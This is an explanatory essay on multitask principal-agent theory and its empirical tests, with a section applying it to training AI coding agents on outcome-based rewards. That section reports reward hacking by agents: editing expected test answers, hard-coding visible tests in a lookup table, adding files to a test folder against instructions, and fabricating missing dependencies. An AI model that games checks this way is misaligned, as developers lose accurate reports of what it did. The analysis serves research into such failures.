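# Multitask principal-agent theory and the neglect of unmeasured duties under strong incentives

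## Rewarding one thing while hoping for another

Multitask principal-agent theory studies jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which the person paying for the work can measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom set out the formal model in 1991. The theory's best-known prediction is that a strong reward for the measured tasks will draw effort away from the others. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a plain-language account of the research behind that year's economics prize, gives the example of teachers. If their salaries depend on pupils' test scores, they may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking, which matter as much but are harder to measure. The same concern now arises in AI, where developers train systems to complete tasks but often don't reward them for following instructions about how to do so.

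The management scholar Steven Kerr described this pattern in 1975, before the multitask model was developed, in a short paper about organisations that reward one kind of behaviour, A, while hoping for another, B. Kerr (1995), *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, updated the paper with new examples. Kerr starts from the premise that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or at least pretend to, often neglecting nearly everything else.

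### The professor and the claims clerk

Society hopes that professors will teach well, but universities reward them almost entirely for research. Few good teachers win teaching awards, and the awards bring little money and brief prestige. Universities rarely punish bad teaching, but they reward publications and punish a lack of them. Another university can also read a professor's list of papers, but it has little way of checking whether the professor taught well. So a professor with one free hour has good reason to spend it on a paper, even if students are worse off. Kerr rejects the cliché that good research and good teaching go together. His argument depends on this, because if the cliché were true, rewarding research would improve teaching as well. The economist De Philippis studied Bocconi University after it greatly strengthened its research incentives in 2005, and found evidence that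 research and teaching competed for effort, which supports Kerr's view.

Kerr's other detailed case comes from the group health claims division of a large American insurance company. The company wanted its clerks to pay surgical claims accurately, and it measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who were underpaid complained loudly, but those who were overpaid usually kept the money and said nothing, so the count missed most overpayments. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations, with different allowances, a patient had undergone. A clerk who wrote to ask would fall behind on another of the company's standards, the percentage of claims paid within two days. New clerks soon learned the informal rule: "When in doubt, pay it out!"

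The division also gave annual merit rises. "Outstanding" workers, at most two in each section, got 5 percent. Nearly everyone else got 4 percent, and people whose negligence might have got them fired at another company got 3 percent. Many clerks did not bother to chase the extra percentage point. By Kerr's account, they also tended to ignore the pay-it-out rule, because an error could lower their rise by only one point. Kerr wrote in 1975 that the merit system neutralised the bad measures, but in 1995 that it made the situation worse. The earlier reading fits his facts better, at least for overpayments, because a bad measure does less damage when little money depends on it. In the later theory's terms, incentive strength was low, meaning that the reward rose very little with each unit of measured performance.

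One rule did have force, since a clerk who was absent or late three times within six months lost the entire rise. Kerr writes that the company hoped for performance but rewarded attendance, and got attendance. But the rule rewarded even attendance imperfectly, because it counted occasions rather than days, so ten consecutive days away were treated the same as two. A clerk in danger of a third absence could prolong the second until the first was more than six months old.

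Kerr's examples are anecdotes, and he does not claim otherwise. In a postscript he recalls that reviewers objected to the paper's tone and that he added some data as part of a compromise to get it published. A few of the later examples require the reader to infer too much. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incapacitated and $125 for finding the person competent, and 570 of the 598 proceedings begun and completed in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. But Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid the same fee either way, and people presumably start such proceedings mostly when they have some cause for concern, so the rate might have been high even with equal fees. His cases make the mechanism easy to believe but give little indication of how large its effect is.

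### Why organisations do it

Kerr offers four causes. The first is fascination with an "objective" criterion. Managers look for simple, quantifiable standards, which work well enough in predictable parts of an organisation but cause trouble elsewhere. The second is overemphasis on highly visible behaviour, such as scoring baskets, when few people notice the passes that set them up. The third is hypocrisy, where the rewarder is already getting the behaviour it wants and only claims to want something else. The fourth is a concern for morality or equity over efficiency. An army might get more determined soldiers by keeping them at the front until the war ends, but still prefer to rotate them so that more people share the danger.

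According to Kerr's 1975 paper, people reward something they do not want only when they are fascinated with objective criteria or overemphasise visible behaviour. Better measurement would not help a hypocrite, who wants the behaviour being rewarded and so has no reason to change the reward, or an army that rotates its soldiers, which has accepted the drawbacks for the sake of fairness.

Kerr also used "reward" to mean more than pay. For the soldiers in his example, the reward that mattered was going home. Soldiers in the Second World War went home when the war was won, while those in Vietnam went home when their tours ended, whether or not the war was won. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008), a chapter in a book on management control, argues that later accounting research narrowed his idea to incentive pay, as if measuring something and paying for it were enough to get it.

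Kerr accepts that people sometimes do good work without being rewarded for it. Some soldiers are patriotic, some players care about the team, and some employees want to do the job well. But then the rewarder "is not causing the behavior desired but is only a fortunate bystander". If professors teach well because they enjoy it, the university's rewards did not produce the good teaching, and the dean has no particular reason to expect it to last if the bonus for publications doubles. Baseline willingness is the work someone does on a duty without any reward for it. Kerr's remark is about who deserves the credit for that work, not how much of it there is or how much survives when the reward for something else goes up.

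### Is it always a folly?

Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, argue that Kerr was too quick to see foolishness, because organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. A police force's official mission is to fight crime, but it also does a lot of necessary work that is more like social work, and rewarding only what serves the official mission would harm both the force and the public. An Eastern European country trying to clean up its environment may have to support a badly polluting factory for a while. An employee in a matrix organisation, who answers to both a product manager and the head of a specialist department, faces demands that nobody can make fully consistent. Boettger and Greer think it is better to teach people to handle inconsistent demands than to expect the organisation to remove them. They consider Kerr's aim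 of an organisation in which "no one needs goodness" impossible, and demeaning to the people involved.

This is a good answer to the suggestion that every inconsistent reward is a sign of bad management. A university wants both research and teaching, and no bonus formula will remove the conflict over a professor's time. It is a weaker answer to the insurance case. Fast payment was a legitimate second goal, but the company could have pursued it without counting only the errors that customers complained about. Occasional audits for overpayments would have given it more information.

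The objection also does not refute Kerr's basic premise. If the organisation rewards A and hopes for B, people still have to do B without a reward, and Boettger and Greer expect training and character to make them do it. In Kerr's terms, the organisation is still a bystander, and they are advising it to improve its luck. That may well be sound advice, but it depends on how well people's goodness holds up as the reward for A gets stronger, which is an empirical question.

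A mismatch between what an employer rewards and what it values is not necessarily a mistake. *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?* (Schnedler, 2008) compares performance measures that weight each task by its importance to the employer with otherwise identical measures that do not. The best measure gives extra weight to the tasks the worker finds easy, because it also has to account for the worker's effort.

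### Principals, agents and contracts

In economists' terms, the *principal* wants work done and sets the reward, and the *agent* does the work. The insurance company is a principal and the clerk is its agent. Clients and lawyers have the same relationship, as do patients and doctors. The *measured task* is the part of the work that the reward depends on. An *unmeasured duty* is a part that the principal wants but the reward does not depend on. For the clerk, the measured task was paying claims quickly and without complaints, and the unmeasured duty was not overpaying.

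The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains that a problem arises only when the principal and the agent have different interests and the principal cannot observe everything the agent does. A fixed salary would be fine if the clerk cared about the company's money as much as the company did. If the company could see every careless decision, it could penalize the carelessness itself.

Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his Nobel lecture, gives the standard version with a single task. The agent chooses a level of effort, *e*, which the principal cannot see. She sees only a result, *x*, which depends on effort and also on luck, written ε. In the simplest case

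*x* = *e* + ε.

Before the work starts, the principal offers an *incentive contract*, *s*(*x*), which states what she will pay for each possible result, *x*. She keeps the remainder, *x* − *s*(*x*). The agent gets the value of the pay minus the cost of the effort, *u*(*s*(*x*)) − *c*(*e*). A workable contract must be attractive enough for the agent to accept, and it must make the effort the principal wants the agent's own best choice. Pay that depends on results also depends partly on luck, and most people dislike that risk, so the principal has to pay them extra to take it.

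Holmström warns against taking "effort" literally, since it can stand for care, attention or any other choice that the principal cannot observe. He also assumes that work is burdensome to the agent only beyond some base level, which allows for Kerr's conscientious employee. The single-task version cannot describe a professor choosing between a lecture and a paper. The 1991 model filled this gap by letting the agent divide effort among several tasks. Holmström calls Kerr's article famous and agrees with its warning about paying aggressively for whatever is easy to measure, but finds it "rather thin" on other ways to provide incentives.

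### Training an AI agent on outcomes

An AI agent here means a language model that can carry out a task over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads files, writes code and runs commands. Suppose a developer gives one a program with a bug and some tests, which are short pieces of code that check whether the program gives the right answers. The developer tells the agent to make the tests pass without editing them. The ban on editing the tests is a *side constraint*, a limit on how the agent may do the task.

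Developers train such agents partly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model using a score for each attempt rather than a worked answer to copy. With an *outcome-based reward*, the score depends only on whether the final result passes a check. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the areas where this is practical, including mathematics, formal proofs and games. For code, the check is running the tests.

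*ReSyn* (2026), a paper on producing training tasks automatically, describes the cycle. The training program picks a task and the model produces a batch of attempts, *a*₁ to *a*_G. A checking program, the verifier *V*, gives each attempt a reward

*r*ᵢ = *V*(*a*ᵢ),

which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program then changes the model's internal numbers slightly, so that attempts like those that scored 1 become more likely and attempts like those that scored 0 become less likely. It repeats this over a large number of tasks.

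Suppose the agent makes eight attempts to fix the bug. Five fail, two repair the faulty code, and one changes the expected answer in the test file to whatever the broken program already prints. If the verifier runs the tests as the agent left them, three attempts score 1, and the update makes both the repair and the prohibited edit more likely. A more careful developer would restore the original tests before scoring, and the attempt that only changed the test would then fail. But an agent that repaired the code and also tampered with the tests would still score 1, the same as one that left them alone, so keeping out of the test file would remain an unmeasured duty.

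Many versions of the method, including the formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, add a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. If the reference model tended to follow instructions, the penalty should help preserve that habit, though it does not target it specifically. The book also says that scoring solutions with a fixed check avoids the errors of a learned scoring model, and that the only remaining way to fail is for the model being trained to find solutions that pass without being correct. This is too optimistic for a task with a side constraint, because the agent can break a rule while producing correct code.

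The problem also arises outside automatic tests. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that when a second model judges whether a response follows a complicated prompt, the response may meet some requirements and miss others but still receive a single pass or fail.

The example is simplified but plausible. Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a system scores well on a training or test measure in a way that defeats the measure's purpose. *SpecBench* (2026) documents coding agents that stored the answers to the visible tests in a lookup table instead of writing the real program. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, lists changing the tests as a known shortcut. It also reproduces a milder case, in which an agent recalls being told that it doesn't "have to" modify the tests and then adds a new file to the test folder. Whether that broke the instruction is debatable,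 and such ambiguity makes side constraints hard to check. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) studied agents that set up software and sometimes invented substitutes for missing components. Explicitly prohibiting this made it less common but did not stop it. The samples were small, but some agents broke rules they had just quoted. None of this establishes that outcome-based training caused the behaviour.

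From the principal's side, the coding agent's situation looks much like the insurance clerk's. The company counted only the errors that customers complained about. The developer's check detects failing tests but not how the agent got them to pass. In both cases the principal wants the duty done but rewards something else. The agents are less obviously alike. The clerk arrived with his own wants, worked out what the company was counting and decided what to do about it. The coding agent receives no pay it can spend, and the reward changes the model itself. Does an agent made this way neglect its unmeasured duties as the clerk did, and for similar reasons?

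## How pay for one task draws effort from another

Kerr described clerks who let overpayments through because nobody counted them, but he offered no way to predict how much neglect a given reward will cause, or which jobs are safe from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) supplied a way in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their main example is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected the bonus to make teachers work harder, while opponents thought a flat salary would do less harm. In the model, either side can be right, depending mostly on whether work on one task makes work on the other harder or easier.

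### The teacher's choice

Suppose a teacher puts effort *t*₁ into basic skills and effort *t*₂ into higher-order thinking. Her efforts have a personal cost, *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂), which covers tiredness, boredom and whatever else she could have done with the time. They bring the school a benefit, *B*(*t*₁, *t*₂). Both are amounts of money. The school can't see either effort, but it has a test of basic skills, with the result

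*x* = *t*₁ + ε,

where ε is luck, which averages zero and has variance *s*². A noisier test has a larger *s*². The school has no measure at all of thinking skills, so basic skills are the measured task and thinking skills are the unmeasured duty.

The teacher's pay rises in a straight line with the test result:

*w* = *a*·*x* + *b*.

Here *b* is a fixed salary, and *a* is the pay rate, the extra money she gets for each extra unit of test result. The pay rate represents incentive strength in the model.

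The number *r* stands for how much she dislikes having her income depend on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom choose a utility function under which an uncertain income is worth its average, less a risk charge of ½·*r* times its variance. The lucky part of her pay is *a*·ε, which has variance *a*²·*s*². After subtracting her effort cost, the contract is worth as much to her as a certain payment of

*a*·*t*₁ + *b* − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½·*r*·*a*²·*s*².

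She then chooses her efforts. The salary and the risk charge are the same whatever she does, so she only has to compare the extra pay with the extra cost. Let *C*₁ be the marginal cost of basic-skills work, meaning the cost per unit of doing slightly more of it, and let *C*₂ be the marginal cost of thinking-skills work. She keeps adding to each until the next bit of work costs exactly what it earns:

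*C*₁ = *a* and *C*₂ = 0.

In *Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments*, Zuo (2024) uses the rule that the pay rate on each task equals that task's marginal cost, for any number of tasks.

The school pays nothing for thinking skills, so the teacher works on them only if she would rather do some of that work than none, perhaps because she enjoys it. Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume this baseline willingness. Economists studying a single task usually assume that the agent does nothing without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is harmless with one task, because the work someone would do anyway doesn't affect the best contract. With two tasks it can matter a great deal, because a reward for one may draw away effort that the agent would have given freely to the other. Zuo assumes instead that the agent finds every bit of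 effort burdensome. Such an agent would never work on an unmeasured duty, so a bonus for another task would have no effort to draw away from it.

If the school raises *a*, the teacher does more work on basic skills. The effect on thinking skills depends on *C*₁₂, how much a little more work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other. If *C*₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. For example, an evening spent marking practice tests may leave her too tired to prepare a debate. If *C*₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements. Working out why pupils get fractions wrong, for instance, may make it easier to plan a lesson on reasoning about them.

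Let *C*₂₂ be how quickly the marginal cost of thinking-skills work rises as she does more of it. She has to keep *C*₂ at zero, so for each unit she adds to *t*₁ she changes *t*₂ by

−*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

This number measures effort substitution. Kerr's dean can use it to predict what will happen to good teaching if the bonus for publications doubles. If research doesn't make teaching any harder, professors will put as much effort into teaching as before. If it does, they will cut back on teaching by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ for every unit of research they add.

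### The best pay rate

The school and the teacher can divide the gains however they like by changing *b*. The best contract is therefore the one with the largest total surplus:

*B*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) − ½·*r*·*a*²·*s*².

Suppose the school raises *a* just enough to get one more small unit of work on basic skills. That unit is worth *B*₁ to the school and costs the teacher *C*₁, which equals *a*, so the net gain is *B*₁ − *a*. If the tasks are substitutes, she also does *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ fewer units of work on thinking skills. Each of those units was worth *B*₂ to the school, and giving it up saves her nothing because *C*₂ is zero, so the loss is *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

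The teacher also bears more risk. If *C*₁₁ is how quickly the marginal cost of basic-skills work rises, the extra unit of work takes an increase in the pay rate of *C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂. Each unit of increase in the pay rate adds *r*·*s*²·*a* to the risk charge. At the best rate the gain exactly covers the lost work and the added risk:

*B*₁ − *a* − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ = *r*·*s*²·*a*·(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂).

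Solving for *a* gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula:

*a* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂·*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*·*s*²·(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

The top of the fraction is the value of a unit of basic-skills work, less the value of the thinking-skills work it displaces. The bottom is a discount for risk. It equals 1 if the test has no noise or the teacher doesn't mind risk, and it grows as the test gets noisier or the teacher more averse to risk.

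If *C*₁₂ is zero, the formula reduces to *B*₁/(1 + *r*·*s*²·*C*₁₁), the same as for a job with a single task. The school can then set the reward for test results without considering thinking skills, because the teacher will put as much effort into them as before.

The recommended incentive depends on the sign of *C*₁₂. The numerator is greater than *B*₁ when the tasks are complements, because each unit of tested work brings some untested work with it, and less than *B*₁ when they are substitutes.

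Pay for one task changes effort on another only if the tasks interact in the agent's cost of effort. A school may value basic skills and thinking skills more together than apart, but this doesn't make it easier for the teacher to provide both. Likewise, a university may benefit from having both research and teaching, but a bonus for research improves teaching only if doing research makes it easier for the professor to teach.

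### A worked example

Suppose the teacher's cost is

*C* = ½·(*t*₁² + *t*₂²) + *g*·*t*₁·*t*₂ − (*t*₁ + *t*₂).

The squared terms make each kind of work more burdensome as she does more of it. The last term is her baseline willingness, since it makes the first bit of each kind of work a pleasure. The number *g* is *C*₁₂, so the tasks are substitutes if *g* is positive and complements if it is negative. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are both 1. The school's benefit is *B* = *t*₁ + 2·*t*₂, which makes thinking skills worth twice as much as basic skills, and the test has no noise. The teacher's two conditions become

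*t*₁ + *g*·*t*₂ − 1 = *a* and *t*₂ + *g*·*t*₁ − 1 = 0.

Solving them for two values of *g* gives these results:

| *g* | Pay rate | Basic skills | Thinking skills | School's benefit | Teacher's cost | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 8 |
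| −0.5 | 1 | 3.33 | 2.67 | 8.67 | −1.33 | 10 |
| −0.5 | 2 | 4.67 | 3.33 | 11.33 | 0.67 | 10.67 |

When the two tasks are substitutes, with *g* at 0.5, each extra unit of work on basic skills displaces half a unit of work on thinking skills. Work on thinking skills is worth twice as much per unit, so the school's benefit stays at 2 whatever it pays. Only the teacher's net enjoyment of her work changes, falling from 0.67 on a flat salary to zero at a pay rate of 1. The best pay rate is therefore zero, even though the school measures basic skills perfectly. At a pay rate of 1, test results would be triple those on a flat salary, and a school that looked only at them would probably think the bonus a great success.

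The flat salary is the best contract available, but it still leaves the teacher doing too little work on thinking skills. If the school could also measure thinking skills, it would pay 1 per unit for basic skills and 2 per unit for thinking skills. The teacher would then do 0.67 units of basic skills and 2.67 of thinking skills, for a total surplus of 4.67. Under the flat salary, the teacher does the same amount of basic skills but two units less of thinking skills. Removing the bonus prevents the harm it causes, but a flat salary can't motivate the teacher to do more untested work than they would do without extra pay.

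With *g* at −0.5, the tasks are complements and the advice reverses. Each extra unit of basic-skills work brings with it half a unit of thinking-skills work, which is worth another 1 to the school. The best pay rate is therefore 2, twice the direct value of the tested work. At a rate of 3, the surplus falls back to 10. The right contract could thus have no bonus or a very large one, depending on the sign of *g*, which few employers have tried to measure.

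In the single-task theory, a school with a perfect measure of the teacher's results would pay her their full value and let her decide how to work. Holmström showed in 1979 that the best contract should use any signal that adds information about what the agent did. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2016) limits this recommendation to the simplest case, where effort has only one dimension. With several tasks, it may be best to ignore an accurate measure. Holmström adds that employees tend to like measures they can control, such as costs, but that these often cover only part of the value they create.

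The pay rate in the example is exactly zero because of the numbers chosen. If thinking skills were worth 2.5 instead of 2, the formula would give a pay rate of −0.25, so the school would pay the teacher less for better test results. This is hard to put into practice, because she could presumably lower the scores without effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom observe that once an agent can reduce measured performance without effort, negative rates stop being useful, and zero becomes the best rate for a whole range of values. Paying nothing for a useful and perfectly measured task therefore doesn't require a coincidence.

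Noise can reverse their conclusion that the best pay rate is "correspondingly reduced" when the tasks are substitutes, though they don't discuss this. The conclusion is right without noise. With noise, *C*₁₂² also appears in the denominator, where it makes the discount for risk smaller, because a teacher who can easily drop one task responds more strongly to pay for the other. For example, with the same cost function, *r*·*s*² equal to 1, and thinking skills worth only 0.1 per unit, the best rate is 0.50 if the tasks are independent and 0.54 if *g* is 0.5. The warning about substitutes therefore applies when the unmeasured duty is worth a fair amount, as in the cases that worried Kerr.

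Many employers have at least a poor measure of the neglected duty. In Holmström's example, a firm can count a salesperson's sales exactly but can judge their effect on its reputation only from customer feedback. That feedback is selective because unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones. Suppose the commission on sales equals their full value to the firm. Cutting it slightly loses almost no sales value, because selling effort was already at its ideal level, and it makes the salesperson more willing to protect the firm's reputation. The firm can therefore encourage a hard-to-measure duty either by paying for the poor measure or by paying less for whatever competes with the duty. MIT Sloan quotes Holmström's practical version of the rule as "Don't incentivize competing tasks". A school with no measure of thinking skills can only pay less for the competing task.

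### When the tasks are perfect substitutes

For most of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom use a stricter assumption, that the agent cares only about the total amount of work and not about how it divides between the tasks. The cost is then *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), and an hour on one task is as tiring as an hour on the other. The two marginal costs are always equal, so they cannot be *a* for one task and zero for the other unless *a* is zero. Any positive pay rate therefore makes the agent drop the unmeasured duty completely. The formula for the best rate doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent does some of each task.

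In the example, the teacher stops work on thinking skills altogether once the pay rate reaches 1/*g* − 1, for positive values of *g* up to 1. This threshold is 1 when *g* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *g* is 0.9. It falls to zero at *g* = 1, where the tasks are perfect substitutes.

On a flat salary, this last teacher is willing to do one unit of work in total. She doesn't mind how she divides it, so she spends it all on thinking skills, as the school wishes. The school's benefit is 2 and the total surplus is 2.5. With a bonus of 0.01 per unit of test result, she puts 1.01 units of work into basic skills and none into thinking skills, and the surplus falls to 1.51. A larger bonus recovers some of the loss by getting her to work more, but the highest surplus possible with any positive bonus is 2, at a rate of 1.

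A bonus can be worthwhile even when it wipes out an unmeasured duty. If the values are changed so that basic skills are worth 2 per unit and thinking skills 2.5, the flat salary gives a surplus of 3. A pay rate of 2 makes the teacher abandon thinking skills, which are still worth more per unit, but she now produces three units of basic skills and the surplus rises to 4.5. When the two tasks are close in value, extra work on the less valuable one can outweigh the loss of the other. A flat salary is clearly better only when the employer cannot do without the neglected duty, or values it much more highly than the measured task.

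If two tasks are perfect substitutes for the agent, an employer who needs both done has to pay the same rate for each, because the agent would otherwise do only the better-paid one. When the employer has a poor measure of one task, a strong reward for it is too risky for the agent, so the reward for the well-measured task has to be weak as well.

### The home contractor

Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 deals with a duty that the principal cannot do without. It starts from a puzzle about home remodelling contracts. Builders often run late, which can badly disrupt a household, yet few of these contracts reward finishing on time. Homeowners could add such a clause, and similar ones are common in commercial construction.

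Suppose the contractor divides his effort between speed, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which she cannot. Care includes courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice. The tasks are perfect substitutes for him, so only his total effort matters to him. Even for a fixed fee alone, he prefers to put in a certain amount, *T*, rather than less or more. The homeowner values both speed and care, but a job done without any care is worth nothing to her, however quickly he finishes. By Proposition 1, the best linear contract is then a fixed price with no bonus for speed.

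The proof compares a fixed price with the alternatives. For a fixed price, the contractor works *T* units and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care, so he follows the homeowner's wishes. The job has a positive value, his cost of effort is as low as it can be, and his pay carries no risk. If she adds any bonus for speed, he puts all his effort into speed and the job is worth nothing. His cost cannot fall below its level at *T*, so the total surplus is lower than before. If she penalises speed instead, he spends no effort on it, and she gets at most the value of *T* units of care. She could have had that for the fixed price by asking for it, so the penalty gains her nothing.

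The proof doesn't depend on the contractor disliking risk, so the result holds even for a contractor who is indifferent to it. In the single-task explanation for weak incentives, by contrast, a worker who didn't mind risk should get the full value of his results. Under this result, the homeowner should pay no bonus even to a large building firm that could easily bear the risk.

Baseline willingness, however, is essential. If *T* were zero, the contractor would do nothing for a fixed price, and no bonus for speed would get the homeowner any care either. Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for flat pay therefore applies only to people who will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The contractor must also follow the homeowner's wishes when he has no preference of his own. This assumption is fragile when the tasks are perfect substitutes, because a contractor who liked fast work even slightly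 more than careful work would behave as if he had a small bonus for speed and would take no care at all.

Holmstrom and Milgrom think commercial contracts can reward finishing on time because commercial construction is more standardised than work on homes, so buyers can specify and check its quality. They acknowledge another plausible explanation in a footnote: homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would make any agreed deadline meaningless. The absence of deadline clauses from homeowners' contracts fits both explanations. Holmstrom and Milgrom's second example is factory work. Few manufacturers pay by the piece, and those that do often monitor quality carefully, as one would expect if piece rates on their own led workers to neglect it.

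### Employees and independent contractors

Proposition 2 applies the same reasoning to who should own the assets an agent works with. The agent again divides a single stock of effort, this time between producing output, which the firm can measure, and maintaining or improving an asset, such as a machine or the goodwill of customers. Nobody can measure changes in the asset's value well enough to reward them. The proposition assumes that the effort the agent freely gives to both activities is better than any amount of effort on only one.

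If the firm owns the asset, the agent is an employee. Any commission on output would make him neglect the asset completely, so the firm should pay him a fixed wage. If the agent owns the asset, he is an independent contractor, and he has a strong reason to look after it because he keeps whatever value it gains. Without a strong commission on output, he would put too much care into the asset and produce too little. But the contractor bears the risk of both the asset and the commission, while the employee bears none. Employment therefore becomes better relative to independent contracting as the agent's dislike of risk or the noise in either activity increases.

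Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word but a staff reporter a fixed wage. They also describe fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King, which at the time owned about 30 percent of their stores and franchised the rest. A franchisee paid royalties of at most 10 percent of sales, which amounts to a commission of at least 90 percent. The manager of a company-owned store typically received no explicit incentive pay, though the stores were otherwise very similar. In the electronic components industry, the best predictor of whether a firm used its own sales force was how hard it was to measure each salesperson's sales.

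These patterns fit the theory, but they are a fairly weak test of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom themselves give a second explanation for the electronics firms, which is that an employer can forbid its staff to sell other companies' products. That explanation comes from their later propositions, which concern restricting what agents may do and dividing tasks between jobs.

### What the model assumes

The pay scheme is a straight line, which is less arbitrary than it looks. Holmström compares a commission with a bonus for reaching a monthly sales target. Under the bonus, a salesperson who has already reached the target, or is still far from it near the end of the month, may hold back sales to get a head start on the next month. With a commission, the next sale earns the same amount regardless of earlier sales. Kerr's clerks were responding to a similar threshold when they prolonged a second absence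 to avoid a third.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved in 1987 that if the agent can watch results come in and adjust effort continuously, then under their assumptions about risk the best contract is exactly linear in the final total, and the agent works at a steady pace throughout. They consider the model best suited to piece rates and commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, though they acknowledge applying it more widely. The model does not cover rewards with a threshold, such as a single pass mark.

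Perfect substitution is also a simplification, and it favors their conclusions. They acknowledge in their paper that it makes all activities equal substitutes and rules out complements, but under their formula, complements would reverse the advice. Propositions 1 and 2 depend on perfect substitution in their strict form. With a more general quadratic cost, an employee's best commission may not be zero, though it is still smaller than an independent contractor's.

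The agent also knows the pay scheme before starting work. The teacher can work out from her contract what each kind of effort will earn, so the bonus changes her behaviour before she receives any money from it. The school knows her costs and preferences well enough to predict her response. Zuo drops part of this assumption, so that the principal doesn't know how much each task is worth and has to estimate it from past contracts, noisy measurements and the benefits that followed. The agents still know the terms of each contract and choose their best response to it.

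Finally, the agent's preferences are fixed. The cost function *C*, which describes what the teacher finds tiring and what she enjoys, is the same at every pay rate. In the worked example with *g* at 0.5, a pay rate of 1 stops her teaching thinking skills entirely, but she likes teaching them as much as before. If the school withdraws the bonus, she immediately returns to 0.67 units of each kind of teaching.

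## What happened when people were paid on one measure

Few employers know how strongly their workers' tasks compete for effort, but researchers can study what happens when an employer introduces a new reward. They need to compare the people who got the reward with similar people who didn't, or at least with the same people beforehand. They also need their own data on the duty that the employer doesn't measure.

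### A bonus for speed in Chinese factories

The study closest to the model is *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015). They ran nine sessions with 126 workers at five factories in Fujian, in south-eastern China, that made clocks, alarms and GPS devices. The workers did simple jobs such as packing wall clocks or wedging parts into clock mechanisms. Managers recorded how many units each worker finished, but they checked at most 5 percent of the units for quality and kept no record of who had made which, so workers had little risk of being penalised for careless work. The researchers hired inspectors who secretly checked every unit and counted each worker's mistakes.

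A session usually lasted three days. After a first round with no changes, half the workers, chosen at random, got a letter offering a bonus for every unit above an hourly target. The bonus was about 40 percent of base pay. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped.

Compared with the encouraging letter, the bonus raised hourly output by 16.2 percent and the defect rate by 72.4 percent. Mistakes were rare to begin with, so the increase in defects was small in absolute terms. On the raw averages, workers made 0.9 percent of possible mistakes in the first round, 1.2 percent after the encouraging letter and 1.6 percent under the bonus. The rate under the bonus was a third higher than after the letter, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

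The estimate of 72.4 percent comes from a regression of the logarithm of the defect rate. About a quarter of the hourly records contained no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added a tiny number to every record before taking logarithms. They report that the results don't depend on the size of that number. Still, the encouraging letter slightly lowers the defect rate in the regression but raises it in the raw averages. The bonus clearly made workers less careful, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

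Output still rose after subtracting defects. Whether the factories gained depends on how much a faulty alarm costs once it reaches a customer, which Hong and colleagues did not try to estimate.

The average also combines very different results from two groups of workers. In the three factories that normally paid a fixed hourly wage, the bonus raised output by 29.0 percent and the defect rate by 97.0 percent. In the other two, which already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7 percent, with no statistically significant change in defects. The version that Hong and colleagues published in 2018 likewise reports a significant loss of quality only for workers on a fixed wage.

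Piece-rate workers may still sacrifice quality for speed. Among the fixed-wage workers, each 1 percent increase in output came with about 2.2 percent more defects. At that rate, the piece-rate workers' small increase in output would have raised their defects by about 8 percent, which a study of this size could easily miss. The model also implies that a piece rate would have lowered the quality of their work long before the researchers arrived. The experiment cannot test this, because the two groups did different jobs in different factories.

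### Paid and unpaid care in British general practice

In 2004 the UK's National Health Service introduced the Quality and Outcomes Framework, which tied up to a quarter of family doctors' income to a long list of targets. Its designers made the list long partly to stop doctors from concentrating on a few things. Most of the clinical targets were for specific activities, such as taking a diabetic patient's blood pressure. *Effect of financial incentives on incentivised and non-incentivised clinical activities* (Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2011) used the records of 653,500 patients at 148 English practices to follow 23 activities that the scheme paid for and 19 that it didn't, such as measuring cholesterol in patients with high blood pressure. The scheme began everywhere at once, so no practices outside it could serve as a comparison. The researchers therefore projected the trends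 of the three years to March 2003 and measured how far later care departed from them.

In the scheme's first year, 22 of the 23 paid activities rose significantly above trend, by up to 37.7 percent, while unpaid care as a whole stayed on trend. By the third year, 14 of the paid activities were still above trend, and unpaid care had slipped below it. The shortfall was clearest for nine unpaid activities that involved measuring or testing. Seven of them were significantly below trend, and the group was 5.6 percent below overall. Four of the ten unpaid prescribing activities were also below trend, and one was above.

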